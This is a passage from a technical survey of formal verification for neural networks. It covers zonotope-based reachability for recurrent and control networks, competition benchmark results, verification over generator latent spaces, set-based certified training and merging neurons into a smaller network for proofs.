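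The description of the set could also become very large. Zhang and Xu built the set by cutting it at each neuron and taking the union of the two sides, which can double the number of binary coefficients each time, so ten unstable neurons could produce about a thousand. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a later construction that instead attaches a copy of the bent line to each unstable neuron. This adds one binary coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations per unstable neuron. An ACAS Xu network would then need at most 300 binary coefficients, but the solver may still have to try exponentially many combinations of their values.

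The 2026 method applies to recurrent networks, which pass hidden values from each time step to the next. Zhang and Xu build a single hybrid zonotope of pairs (x₁, x_t), the starting state and the state at step t, both written with the same coefficients. Restricting x₁ to a starting set gives every state the system can reach at step t, and restricting x_t to an unsafe set gives every starting state that leads there. The second calculation is an exact version of input refinement, which is only approximate with zonotopes.

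A user can also cap the number of binary coefficients. The program then represents only the neurons with the largest triangle areas exactly and lets δ vary continuously for the rest. In an illustration with 10 hidden neurons, the reachable set at step 5 shrank as the cap rose. By that step the state has passed through the hidden layer four times, so even this small network can have up to 40 unstable hidden neurons, counting each pass separately.

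### Breaking the network into two-layer problems

ZonoDual, introduced by Jordan and colleagues in 2022, keeps ordinary zonotopes but uses Lagrangian decomposition to divide the verification problem by layers.

Suppose we want a lower bound on the network's output. Make two copies of the values entering each ReLU layer, z_k^A as the result of the previous layer and z_k^B as the input to the next. Instead of requiring the copies to be equal, add the term

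ρ_k · (z_k^A − z_k^B)

to the output, where ρ_k is a vector of prices. On any real run of the network, the copies agree and the term is zero. The minimum of the new problem therefore can't exceed the true minimum, whatever the prices. And since nothing forces neighbouring layers to agree any more, the problem splits into separate ones. For a typical hidden layer, the task is to minimise

ρ_{k+1} · W_{k+1} ReLU(z) − ρ_k · z

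over all z in that layer's enclosure. The program solves these, checks how far the copies disagree, and changes the prices in the direction of the disagreement.

Earlier versions used a box for each layer, so the program could minimise over each neuron separately. With a zonotope, each piece is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, so Jordan and colleagues project the zonotope onto pairs of neurons. Each projection is a polygon, and the minimum must lie at a corner, where an edge crosses an axis, or at the origin.

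Pairing neurons overcomes the limit of single-neuron methods, which gave an upper bound of 3 for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The two neurons' inputs together fill a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Evaluating the sum at the corners and the origin gives a bound of 2, the true maximum. The pairing still ignores any dependence between neurons in different pairs. ZonoDual only computes bounds, so a verifier could also apply it to the subproblems that splitting creates.

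### Comparing two runs of one network

Global robustness concerns every pair of similar inputs, so it needs an enclosure of the difference between two runs. Two separate zonotopes give a poor one. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives z′ in one run and z″ in the other, both between −1 and 1 and at most 0.1 apart. Subtracting the enclosures gives

½(z′ − z″) + ¼(η′ − η″),

which allows a difference of up to 0.55. But ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the true limit is 0.1.

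A differential zonotope stores the difference as a third zonotope alongside the two runs and updates it at every layer. It can then use this fact about ReLU directly. The technique came from checks that two versions of a network behave alike, where both receive the same input. Athavale and colleagues adapt it to one network with two inputs, which requires a new way of writing the inputs. For values between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, they use

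x′ = 0.5 + 0.45β₁ + 0.05β₂ and x″ = 0.5 + 0.45β₁ + 0.05β₃.

The shared β₁ can place the pair almost anywhere in the range, and β₂ and β₃ separate the two values by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that these formulas produce all the permitted pairs and no others. Using identical formulas for both inputs would be unsound, because it covers only pairs whose two values are equal.

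No useful classifier gives the same label to both inputs in every similar pair, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. An earlier definition of the property therefore applied only when the network was confident about the first input. Athavale and colleagues require it to be confident about both. Suppose a picture has a 95% score for "dog" and a slightly altered copy has a 60% score for "cat". With a threshold of 80%, this is a violation under the earlier definition but not under the new one. The new definition makes sense if a person reviews every low-confidence answer. However, a network can pass by rarely being confident, so readers also need to know what share of inputs clear the threshold.

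The TwoSafe tool handled networks with 500 ReLU neurons, or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. The previous method had handled up to 15 neurons.

### When the output becomes the next input

A network that controls a physical system reads the system's state at each step, chooses an action, and receives the resulting state as its next input. The enclosure of the states at one step becomes the input set for the next, so any states it includes that the system can't reach also go through the network.

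A contrived loop with a single state x shows how quickly this can go wrong. Without control, x doubles at each step. The controller outputs u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, and the next state is 2x + 1.5u, so the true state halves at each step. If x lies between −r and r, each neuron's zonotope has an error of ±r/4. Multiplied by 1.5, the two errors add ±0.75r to the true range of ±0.5r, so the enclosure grows by a quarter even though the true range halves.

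| Set | Width after one step | Width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | × 1.25 | × 9.3 |
| Constrained zonotope | × 0.75 | × 0.056 at most |
| Polynomial zonotope | × 0.69 | × 0.024 |
| Hybrid zonotope | × 0.5 | × 0.001 |

The polynomial zonotope does well here because both neurons contain the same squared term, which cancels in u. The slack matters most when it makes the enclosure grow instead of shrink, because the enclosure then gets worse with every further step.

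*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition on such loops. The report compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the controller. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the controller and Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) for the physical system. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models. The table shows how long each tool took to prove the property on some of the benchmarks.

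| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 65.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

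The quadrotor result is the best evidence for polynomial zonotopes. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and acts 50 times. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only from a box with sides a hundredth as long. But the tools also differ in how they analyse the physical system, which may explain part of the gap. The double pendulum result is evidence against polynomial zonotopes, because JuliaReach proved it with ordinary zonotopes by splitting the starting set into 72 boxes, while CORA reached no verdict.

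The fourth tool, immrax, is hard to compare with the rest. It assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which makes the single-pendulum property that the other three proved false. For a benchmark on controlling a rotating body, its results table lists a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

Two benchmarks remain unsolved as specified. In the docking task, simulated trajectories look stable, but CORA's enclosure grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved safety condition, which limits speed according to distance. The other task is to balance a pole on a cart for 10 seconds with an action every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA verified this task only with the starting range reduced to 40% in each dimension.

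### Curves that fit the whole range

Tools that use polynomials must first approximate functions such as the sigmoid with polynomials. They usually use a Taylor expansion, which matches the function at the centre of the range. Xie and Alanwar point out that this approximation fails on wide ranges, however high the polynomial's degree.

A sigmoid that switches between two control modes, 1/(1 + exp(−x/τ)), is smooth for every real x but becomes infinite at the imaginary points x = ±iπτ. Its Taylor expansion around the switching point therefore converges only within a distance of πτ. For a sharp switch with τ = 0.1, that is about 0.31 on either side, and beyond it, raising the degree makes the error worse. A Chebyshev expansion fits the whole range at once, as the quadratic for ReLU in the first table does. It has no such limit, although wider ranges need a higher degree.

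For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. Xie and Alanwar changed only the expansion and kept everything else the same, so the expansion accounts for the difference. On some control loops, the change produced a proof where the result had been "unknown". It made no difference in 280 paired runs on systems whose equations were already polynomials. Their proofs apply to a discrete-time version of each system, and covering the continuous motion would need a further error term.

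### How large the networks are

Critics often object that these sets don't scale to large networks, and the reported sizes partly support this. No controller in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. TwoSafe's largest network has 500 neurons, and the recurrent example has 10. In 2018, DeepZ handled a network with 88,500 hidden units using plain zonotopes, though that network was trained to make the proof easy.

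The objection is strongest for hybrid zonotopes, because their exactness depends on a mixed-integer program that gets harder with every unstable neuron. For polynomial zonotopes, the number of inputs matters more. A polynomial of degree four has up to 1,820 terms in 12 variables and up to 16 billion in 784, so a verifier of image classifiers would have to discard almost all of them.

Neuron counts also understate the work in a control loop. The quadrotor's 192 hidden neurons are each evaluated 50 times, so its proof covers 9,600 activations in sequence. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues reject the objection for their analog circuits. These circuits are small because manufacturing variations build up from layer to layer until the outputs are no longer useful, and a tighter set can't remove real variation.

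The extra computation for tighter sets is easiest to justify when the network has few inputs and the enclosure must pass through it many times, as with the quadrotor. For a single pass over an image, verifiers that use linear bounds with splitting have so far proved more properties than those that use star sets.

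## Input sets taken from a generative model or an embedding

Using tighter sets doesn't fix an input set that contains the wrong inputs. A box around a picture includes pure noise but leaves out a slightly rotated copy of the picture. One alternative is to generate the inputs with a decoder, a second network trained to turn a few numbers into a realistic picture. The space of those numbers is the decoder's latent space. Here the term has its usual machine-learning meaning and doesn't refer to the cube of coefficients that the input and output zonotopes share.

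### A decoder in front of the network

Let D be the decoder and Φ the network to be verified. The verifier joins them into one deeper network, Φ(D(z)), and takes a small region of latent space as the input set. A proof then covers every image the decoder generates from that region.

Suppose two pixels brighten together, so that x₁ = 0.6 + 0.2z and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.2z, with z between −1 and 1. The network chooses class 1 when x₁ > x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ is always 0.2, so the network chooses class 1 for every such picture. In the smallest box around these pictures, x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. The box contains the picture (0.4, 0.6), which the network puts in class 2. This is a genuine counterexample for the box, so splitting the box into smaller ones cannot prove that the network always chooses class 1 there.

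The decoder in this example is linear, so its pictures form a zonotope with centre (0.6, 0.4) and generator (0.2, 0.2). A trained decoder contains activation functions, which make the set of pictures curved, so the verifier has to enclose it layer by layer.

The metaroom benchmark discards this kind of dependence. Its pictures come from a camera that moves along one line or turns about one axis, so a single number describes each picture. But Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark file gives separate limits for all 5,376 pixel values. The camera movements are tiny, such as 0.00001 metres, perhaps because larger ones would make the box formed by these limits too loose.

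Splitting becomes practical with few inputs, since halving each of eight latent inputs once gives only 256 boxes. But the decoder adds layers, and the last one usually has one activation function per pixel. The approximation errors from these layers build up before the picture reaches the network we want to verify.

### Slanted digits

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as fog on a road camera. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generator on pairs of clean and altered pictures. For a clean picture x, the input set is

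{G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Here μ(x) is the typical latent code for an alteration of x, and σ(x) is the spread of such codes, so the radius δ is measured in standard deviations. Two further networks compute μ(x) and σ(x).

The dist-shift benchmark joins such a generator to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the alteration is a shear, which slants the digit. The combined network has 792 inputs, but only eight vary, because the other 784 are the pixels of the fixed clean picture. In the 2026 competition, six tools, including CORA, solved all 72 properties, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8.

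In 2022 the main difficulty was the generator's last layer, which has 784 sigmoids for an image of a digit and 3,072 for a small colour image. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid can't be split into two straight pieces. Wu and colleagues start with one straight line above each sigmoid and one below, and search for a counterexample. If a candidate counterexample gives a sigmoid an output that doesn't match its input, the program rules out the false value by adding a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve, and searches again. It adds at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round. Adding detailed bounds to every sigmoid at the start was much slower.

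On one pair of networks, the straight lines alone proved robustness to shear up to an average δ of 0.104. Splitting the ReLU neurons as well raised this to 0.139, and each proof took about 8 seconds. Refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157, but each proof took 84 seconds.

The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified digits Wu and colleagues could verify for several alterations, with the average time.

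| Alteration | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99, 3 s | 96, 5 s | 89, 14 s |
| Scale | 95, 8 s | 84, 31 s | 3, 123 s |
| Shear | 76, 21 s | 4, 103 s | 0, 136 s |
| Rotation | 51, 39 s | 11, 80 s | 1, 178 s |

Each alteration has its own generator, and the same δ can mean a large change in one and a small change in another, so the rows can't be used to rank the alterations by difficulty.

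### Five inputs and 68 million parameters

The cGAN benchmark includes the generator in the network being verified. A conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) consists of a generator, which produces images that match a given condition, and a discriminator, which evaluates them. Here the generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The discriminator then estimates the distance from the image. Each property restricts the five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

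A counterexample may mean that the generator placed the vehicle incorrectly in the image or that the discriminator gave the wrong output for a correct image. A proof is also ambiguous, because matching errors in the two networks would cancel out.

The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and the combined networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Some contain a vision transformer. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 properties and falsified 12. Of the zonotope tools, PyRAT also proved 8, while CORA proved none and found 7 counterexamples.

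The linearizenn benchmark has almost as few inputs and is much easier. Two of its four inputs give an aircraft's sideways position and heading on a taxiway, and the other two are latent variables for the surroundings. A generator produces an image of the view from the aircraft, and a controller uses the image to steer. The properties require the steering command to stay close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools solved all 60. These networks have about 203,000 parameters, so the size of the combined network probably affects the difficulty more than the difference of one input.

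### The latent region as an input zonotope

Zonotope refinement needs no change to work with a decoder, because the decoder and the network together form one network. In the dist-shift design, if ‖z‖ is the largest absolute entry of z, the input zonotope has centre μ(x) and generators diag(δσ(x)). The condition Cβ ≤ d then discards latent codes, along with the whole images they decode to. A counterexample is also a latent code, so the decoder can turn it into an image for a person to inspect.

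Having few inputs removes one of refinement's main weaknesses. With 784 equally weighted pixels, the box shrinks only if the overlap with the unsafe set is below about 0.25% of the total weight. With eight latent inputs the limit rises to 25%, and with five it rises to 40%. This fits the results on dist-shift, where refinement reduced the number of subproblems tenfold.

The zonotope doesn't necessarily get smaller, though. It reaches the digit classifier with eight columns for the latent inputs, 784 for the errors of the sigmoids, and more for the generator's hidden layers, whereas a plain pixel box would have only 784 columns. A loose enclosure of the decoder can therefore still stall refinement, which may partly explain why CORA proved nothing on the cGAN benchmark.

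### Steering from eight numbers

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a different shape for the latent region, a convex polytope. They record camera pictures and steering commands in a driving simulator, shrink the pictures to 80 × 64 grey pixels, and train an encoder and a decoder with eight latent dimensions. The encoder turns each picture into a latent code, which they pair with the picture's steering command. For a range of commands, such as all left turns, they sample the matching codes and take their convex hull, the smallest convex polytope that contains them. They can also enlarge the polytope slightly to allow for edge cases.

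α,β-CROWN then verifies the decoder and the steering network together over this polytope. A zonotope method could enclose the polytope in a box or represent it exactly as a constrained zonotope.

Two properties require the network not to steer right on left-turn codes, or left on right-turn codes. Three others require the command to stay within the range that defines the polytope. For clean pictures, both steering networks satisfied all five, and each proof took between 0.37 and 0.82 seconds. Parameshwaran and Wang then retrained the encoder and decoder on pictures with altered brightness or motion blur. Of 50 further checks, 45 succeeded. The most serious failure was that one network no longer met the right-turn property when brightness varied by up to 50%. Their "UNSAT" label covers every property that the tool couldn't establish, so a failure need not mean that it found a counterexample.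 (Their labels are the reverse of VNN-LIB's.)

They also ran α,β-CROWN directly on the pixels for four of the brightness checks. Each took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, 7 to 11 times as long as the corresponding check in latent space, even though the decoder makes the combined network deeper. However, the two methods use different input sets, so they prove different statements.

Parameshwaran and Wang treat a proof over the latent space as equivalent to a proof about camera images, but their argument establishes this only for images the decoder generates. To extend the result to camera images, they assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the steering command by at most ε, and they aim for an ε of about 1% of the command. If the command is at most 0 for every reconstruction, it could still be as high as ε for the original image. To guarantee a command of at most 0 for the original,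 the verifier would have to prove that the command is at most −ε for every reconstruction, and the properties include no such margin.

The polytope also leaves out unusual pictures, because it uses only codes within two standard deviations of the mean, measured as a straight-line distance. If the codes were normally distributed with the same spread in all eight dimensions, only 14% of them would be that close.

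### Taking the decoder out of the proof

A decoder can also make a proof misleading. If it never learned to generate glasses, every image in the input set shows a face without them. The verifier may then report that glasses don't affect the classifier, although it has never analysed a face with glasses. A more capable decoder reduces this risk but makes verification harder.

*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) proposes a method that avoids sending the set through a decoder. The method splits the classifier into early layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, and remaining layers, which turn the features into a class. It attaches an encoding head after the early layers. This small invertible network maps the features to a latent space with the same number of dimensions. The verifier starts from a region of this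 latent space, applies the inverse of the encoding head to get a set of features, and passes that set through the remaining layers. The method still trains a decoder, but only to shape the latent space and to display counterexamples.

Because the encoding head is invertible, the set includes the exact features of the original picture, even if the decoder would reconstruct it poorly. If the early layers produce the same features for a face with and without glasses, the rest of the classifier receives the same input for both, so the glasses don't affect its output.

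An experiment compared this method with decoders of increasing depth on a classifier that predicts gender from 64 × 64 photographs of faces. Each of the 100 queries joins the latent codes of two pictures that show the head in different poses.

| Method | Activations to analyse | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Time per safe query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
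| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Invertible head, late cut | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Invertible head, earlier cut | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The deepest of the three decoders produced the most realistic images, but the verifier couldn't complete any proofs with it. Verification with the invertible head was much faster, because the verifier skipped both the decoder and the classifier's early layers. The counts of safe queries are harder to compare, since each method defines its own latent space and therefore its own input set.

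The classifier's early layers also help define the set on which it is tested. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that these layers and the encoding head can be regarded as one independent encoder, as in the older design. This doesn't fully answer the concern. If the early layers mishandle a half-turned head and give it features far from those of both end poses, the line between the end poses misses those features, so the proof doesn't cover them.

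A line segment between two codes is a zonotope with a single generator. If the encoding head is one linear layer, its inverse is linear too, so the zonotope passes through the inverse without error. (The formula printed for these segments gives every latent dimension its own multiplier, which would describe the whole box between the two codes.) Boxes around one code were much harder to verify than segments. With 32 latent dimensions, the largest half-width Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify was 0.01, and they verified fewer than 10% of queries at that size.

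### Paraphrases in a box

The safeNLP benchmark works with embeddings of whole sentences, because text has no pixels to vary and changing one letter can change the meaning. An embedding represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and similar sentences get similar lists. The first of the benchmark's two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which a chatbot may be legally required to admit. The second concerns medical questions, where a chatbot could give harmful advice.

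For each sentence of the class to be recognised, the designers make variants by altering characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, write paraphrases. The embedding model Sentence-BERT turns the variants into lists of numbers, and the input set is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The property to verify is that a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons gives every point in the box the same class as the original sentence. The embedding model runs before verification and isn't part of the proof, so the only network to be analysed is the classifier, which is very small.

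The box loosely describes the paraphrases. If it contains just two embeddings that differ in every coordinate, they lie at opposite corners, and the box has about a billion other corners. Many of these may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

The best tools in 2026 settled all 1,080 properties. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662, even though the classifiers had been trained to resist attacks inside these boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and without a decoder that turns it back into a sentence, nobody can tell from it whether a real user could trigger the error.

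### What the generator leaves out

The main objection to all these designs is that the proof covers only inputs that the generator can produce or the box contains. Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but reply that a counterexample is useful either way, because someone can look at the image and decide whether the classifier or the generator failed. If the generator failed, the image shows where it needs more training data. This doesn't help when the verifier returns a proof, because there is then no image to show what the generator left out.

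Hanspal and Lomuscio recommend latent sets for changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as a new viewpoint or a partly hidden object. The practical alternative is testing, which cannot cover the infinitely many pictures in a latent region.

Wu and colleagues also cite a statistical result that if a generative model of their kind is trained well enough, then with high probability every real altered picture lies within a small distance β of a picture decoded from some code z with ‖z‖ ≤ α. For a proof to use this result, δ must be at least α, and the verifier must also allow for the distance β. Zonotopes need no extra generators to allow for β, because each sigmoid in the decoder's last layer already has an error generator that the verifier can lengthen by β. Wu and colleagues verify only the generated pictures, without this margin.

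The proved radii are also small, averaging at most 0.157 standard deviations for shear. In one dimension, ±0.157 standard deviations covers about 12% of a normal distribution, and a region with the same radius in more dimensions covers less. The proof therefore does not cover most of the slants that the generator would draw at random.

Hanspal and Lomuscio measured two parts of the gap for their own method. First, they encoded pictures of an object in intermediate poses and computed how far the codes lay from the line between the codes of the two end poses. The distances were mostly small compared with those in an untrained latent space, and extra training reduced them further, but the verdicts hardly changed. Second, they decoded each counterexample and ran the full classifier on the resulting picture. The classifier misclassified 85% of these pictures for traffic signs and 70% for clothing,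 but only 34% for faces. A local search starting from the failed cases raised these shares to 92%, 96% and 100%, so most of the counterexamples had a picture nearby that the full classifier misclassified.

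## Training or shrinking a network so that it can be verified

Splitting, refinement and tighter sets don't change the network. If these methods don't produce a proof, developers can train the network so that its enclosures stay small, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate. The verifier can also check a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original.

### Training on bounds

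Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Adversarial training uses attacks to find bad inputs near each example and reduces the loss on those inputs too. TRADES, a well-established version from 2019, adds a term to the loss that penalizes how far an attack can move the output. Adversarial training makes networks hard to attack, but nothing in the loss keeps the verifier's enclosures small.

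Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the loss from a bound instead. It passes the box around each example through the network with interval arithmetic, then combines the lower bound on the right class's score with the upper bounds on the other classes' scores. No input in the box can produce a worse output than this combination, so if the right class still scores highest, the network is provably robust there. But intervals widen quickly from layer to layer, and keeping them narrow during training may greatly reduce accuracy. SABR, published in 2023, reduces this effect by passing a smaller box through the network, which it positions using an adversarial attack.

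### One step of set-based training

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, pass a zonotope through the network during training and penalise its size. If the output zonotope Y has centre c and generator matrix G, and the correct answer is t, the loss is

(1 − τ) L(t, c) + (τ/ε) ‖Y‖_F.

L is the usual classification loss, and τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. ‖Y‖_F is the F-radius, the measure of size also used to help choose splits, but here it is divided by the number of outputs, n. Dividing by the tolerance ε makes τ easier to tune.

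In a network with a single weight, y = wx, an input range of half-width ε gives an output generator of wε, so the penalty (the second term) is τ|w| and pulls the weight towards zero. In a deeper network, G also contains the approximation errors, so the penalty favours weights that keep those errors small.

One training step on an image x goes as follows.

1. Build the input zonotope with centre x and generators εI.
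2. Pass it through the network, enclosing each activation function as a verifier would, to get c and G.
3. Compute the derivatives of the loss with respect to both. These are c′ = (1 − τ)∇L(t, c) and G′ = (τ/ε) G/(n‖G‖), where ‖G‖ is the F-radius before the division by n.
4. Carry c′ and G′ back through the layers. A linear layer multiplies both by the transpose of its weight matrix. An activation layer multiplies them by its slopes and adds terms for how the slopes and errors depend on the neurons' ranges.
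5. Update each linear layer. If its input zonotope has centre c_in and generators G_in, and c′ and G′ are now the derivatives at its output, the new weights are W − η(c′c_inᵀ + G′G_inᵀ) and the new bias is b − ηc′, where η is the learning rate.

Ordinary training has only the c′c_inᵀ part of the weight update. Koller and colleagues call the pair (c′, G′) a gradient set, because it assigns the gradient c′ + G′β to the output c + Gβ. The G′ part pulls each output towards the centre, whereas IBP uses only the gradient at the worst case. (Their printed formula for G′ has ‖Y‖_F in place of ‖G‖. With their own definition of the F-radius, that makes it n times too large, which a different τ can offset.)

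Training with full generator matrices would be slow, so the program takes two shortcuts. It carries approximation errors forward as intervals and adds them only at the end, and it can replace the box around the image with a zonotope that has one generator per attack instead of one per pixel. Neither shortcut makes a later proof unsound, because the verifier starts again from the full box.

The size of the output set is only an indirect measure of robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 0.1 makes the output zonotope ten times smaller without changing any classification. The classification loss discourages this because it rewards a large gap between the right class's score and the others. The F-radius also counts variation that can't change the classification, such as all the scores rising by the same amount.

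### The price in accuracy

Koller and colleagues trained six-layer convolutional networks with each method. Each cell in the table gives ordinary accuracy, then the share of test images that a single zonotope pass verified without splitting, both in per cent. Both numbers are averages over the best three of five runs.

| Images | Tolerance | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
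| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 99.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 95.9 |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 83.0 / 0 | 46.5 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 37.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.01 | 91.3 / 0 | 72.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 39.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1/255 | 28.1 / 0 | 9.6 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 0.02 |

Set-based training gave better ordinary accuracy than IBP on all four datasets. It also verified more images on the digits and CIFAR-10, but by at most one point. IBP verified seven points more on the house numbers, and on TinyImageNet almost no images could be verified after set-based training. On CIFAR-10, the set-based network's ordinary accuracy was 19 points lower than that of the TRADES network, and still only 38% of the images could be verified.

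A stronger verifier might change the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the set-based network withstood a 40-step attack on 55.2% of the images, but about 17% of all images withstood the attack without being verified. For IBP, this share was only 5%. Splitting could settle some of these cases and would probably help the set-based network more. The test may also understate the IBP network's robustness, because a zonotope's bounds on a neuron can be looser than the plain intervals that IBP trains on.

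Verifying in a single pass is much faster than splitting. Checking 10,000 digits took about half an hour, while Koller and colleagues cite up to 34 hours for digit networks when the verifier splits. Training with sets is slower, at 61 seconds per epoch on the digits, compared with 20 for IBP and 6 for ordinary training.

Raising τ increases the verified share only up to a point. With a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, going from 0 to 0.1 raised the verified share from 32.0% to 41.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 61.4% to 54.9%. At 0.3, accuracy fell to 45.6%, and the verified share fell to 36.1%, since a verifier can't prove that the network is right about an image it gets wrong. The 32.0% at τ = 0 is surprising, because the size penalty is off. However, the classification loss still depends on approximation errors, because they shift the centre of the output zonotope, and using attacks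 to build the input sets probably helps too.

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark on certified training, which means training with provable bounds. α,β-CROWN and ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, both entered it. Scores on competition benchmarks are not certified accuracies, because the designers often remove the easy cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark used CROWN's bounds in training and then left out every image that plain CROWN could verify. They did much the same for two small vision transformers, one of which was trained with a small amount of IBP in its loss. The transformer trained with IBP had higher ordinary accuracy, 62.2% against 59.8%, but they had also trained it for half the tolerance and given it an extra layer, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of IBP.

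### Merging neurons

Retraining does not help someone who must verify a network already in use. Ladner and Althoff leave that network unchanged and build a smaller one for the proof. Their method relies on neurons whose outputs hardly vary over the input set. For example, the outputs of many sigmoid neurons stay close to 0 or 1 for every version of an image within the tolerance.

The program computes a range for each neuron's output and puts neurons into the same bucket if their whole ranges lie within δ of a common value. It then deletes them. Their rows disappear from the weight matrix before the activation layer and their columns from the one after it. To make up for the missing contribution, the program adds an interval to the next layer's bias:

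new bias = b + W_B I_B,

where W_B holds the deleted columns and I_B the ranges of the deleted neurons.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes 2h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃ + 1, where h₁ lies between 0.98 and 1 and h₂ between 0.99 and 1. The first two terms sum to between −1.04 and −0.97, so deleting h₁ and h₂ leaves h₃ plus a bias between −0.04 and 0.03.

For every input in the set, the true contribution lies in that interval, so the smaller network's possible outputs include all the original's outputs. If none of the smaller network's possible outputs is unsafe, the original is safe too. A counterexample for the smaller network may not be one for the original, because the interval also includes values that no input produces. The verifier has to check it by running the original network on the same input.

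The bucket's common value doesn't appear in the new bias. The error stays small because each deleted neuron is nearly constant. This method can't merge two neurons that vary widely but always have the same value, even though they carry the same information.

For ordinary layers, the program places its buckets at the values where the activation function levels off (0 and 1 for the sigmoid, 0 for ReLU). With δ = 0, a ReLU bucket contains only neurons that always output 0, so removing them introduces no error. In convolutional networks, neighbouring pixels often produce similar values away from these levels, so the program centres buckets on the neurons' own ranges.

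Finding the ranges with a full zonotope would require the computation that merging is supposed to save. The program therefore encloses the current zonotope in a box and uses interval arithmetic to find the ranges for the next activation layer. After merging, it passes the zonotope itself, not the box, through the smaller layers. It first tries to keep very few neurons, using binary search to find a suitable δ, and keeps more if the proof fails. In the worst case, it returns to the original network.

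### How far networks shrink

The shares in the table are averages, and they depend on the input set as well as the network.

| Network | Neurons kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 to 6 layers of 256 | 5–15% | all tested images verified |
| Digits, sigmoid, 6 layers of 200 | 42% | no proofs lost |
| Digits, ReLU, 6 layers of 200 | 56% | no proofs lost |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional networks | about 10% | smallest share that allowed a proof |
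| ACAS Xu | 61% | time cut from 7.4 to 4.2 s |

On the sigmoid network, merging more aggressively by raising δ from 0.005 to 0.1 reduced the share of neurons kept from 42% to 24%, but Ladner and Althoff could then verify only 69% of the images they could verify on the original network. On the ReLU network, changing δ barely affected the size, because most of the deleted neurons were always off.

For ACAS Xu, the program merged neurons once for the whole input set, then split the set and reused the smaller network on every piece. This is sound because a range that holds on the whole set also holds on each piece. An earlier method had reduced these networks to 10 neurons, but its output sets had radii of up to 10¹⁷, too wide to prove anything.

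Merging can also start with the input pixels. On a convolutional digit classifier, this left an average of 28 of the 784 inputs and cut the time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. But merging pixels makes input refinement less effective, because a deleted pixel's coefficient no longer appears in the output formula. Merging hidden neurons has the same effect to a lesser degree.

Merging usually makes the enclosure slightly looser, so it won't help when a proof fails because of approximation errors. It makes each pass faster, which leaves more time for splitting.

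### A loss that proves the property

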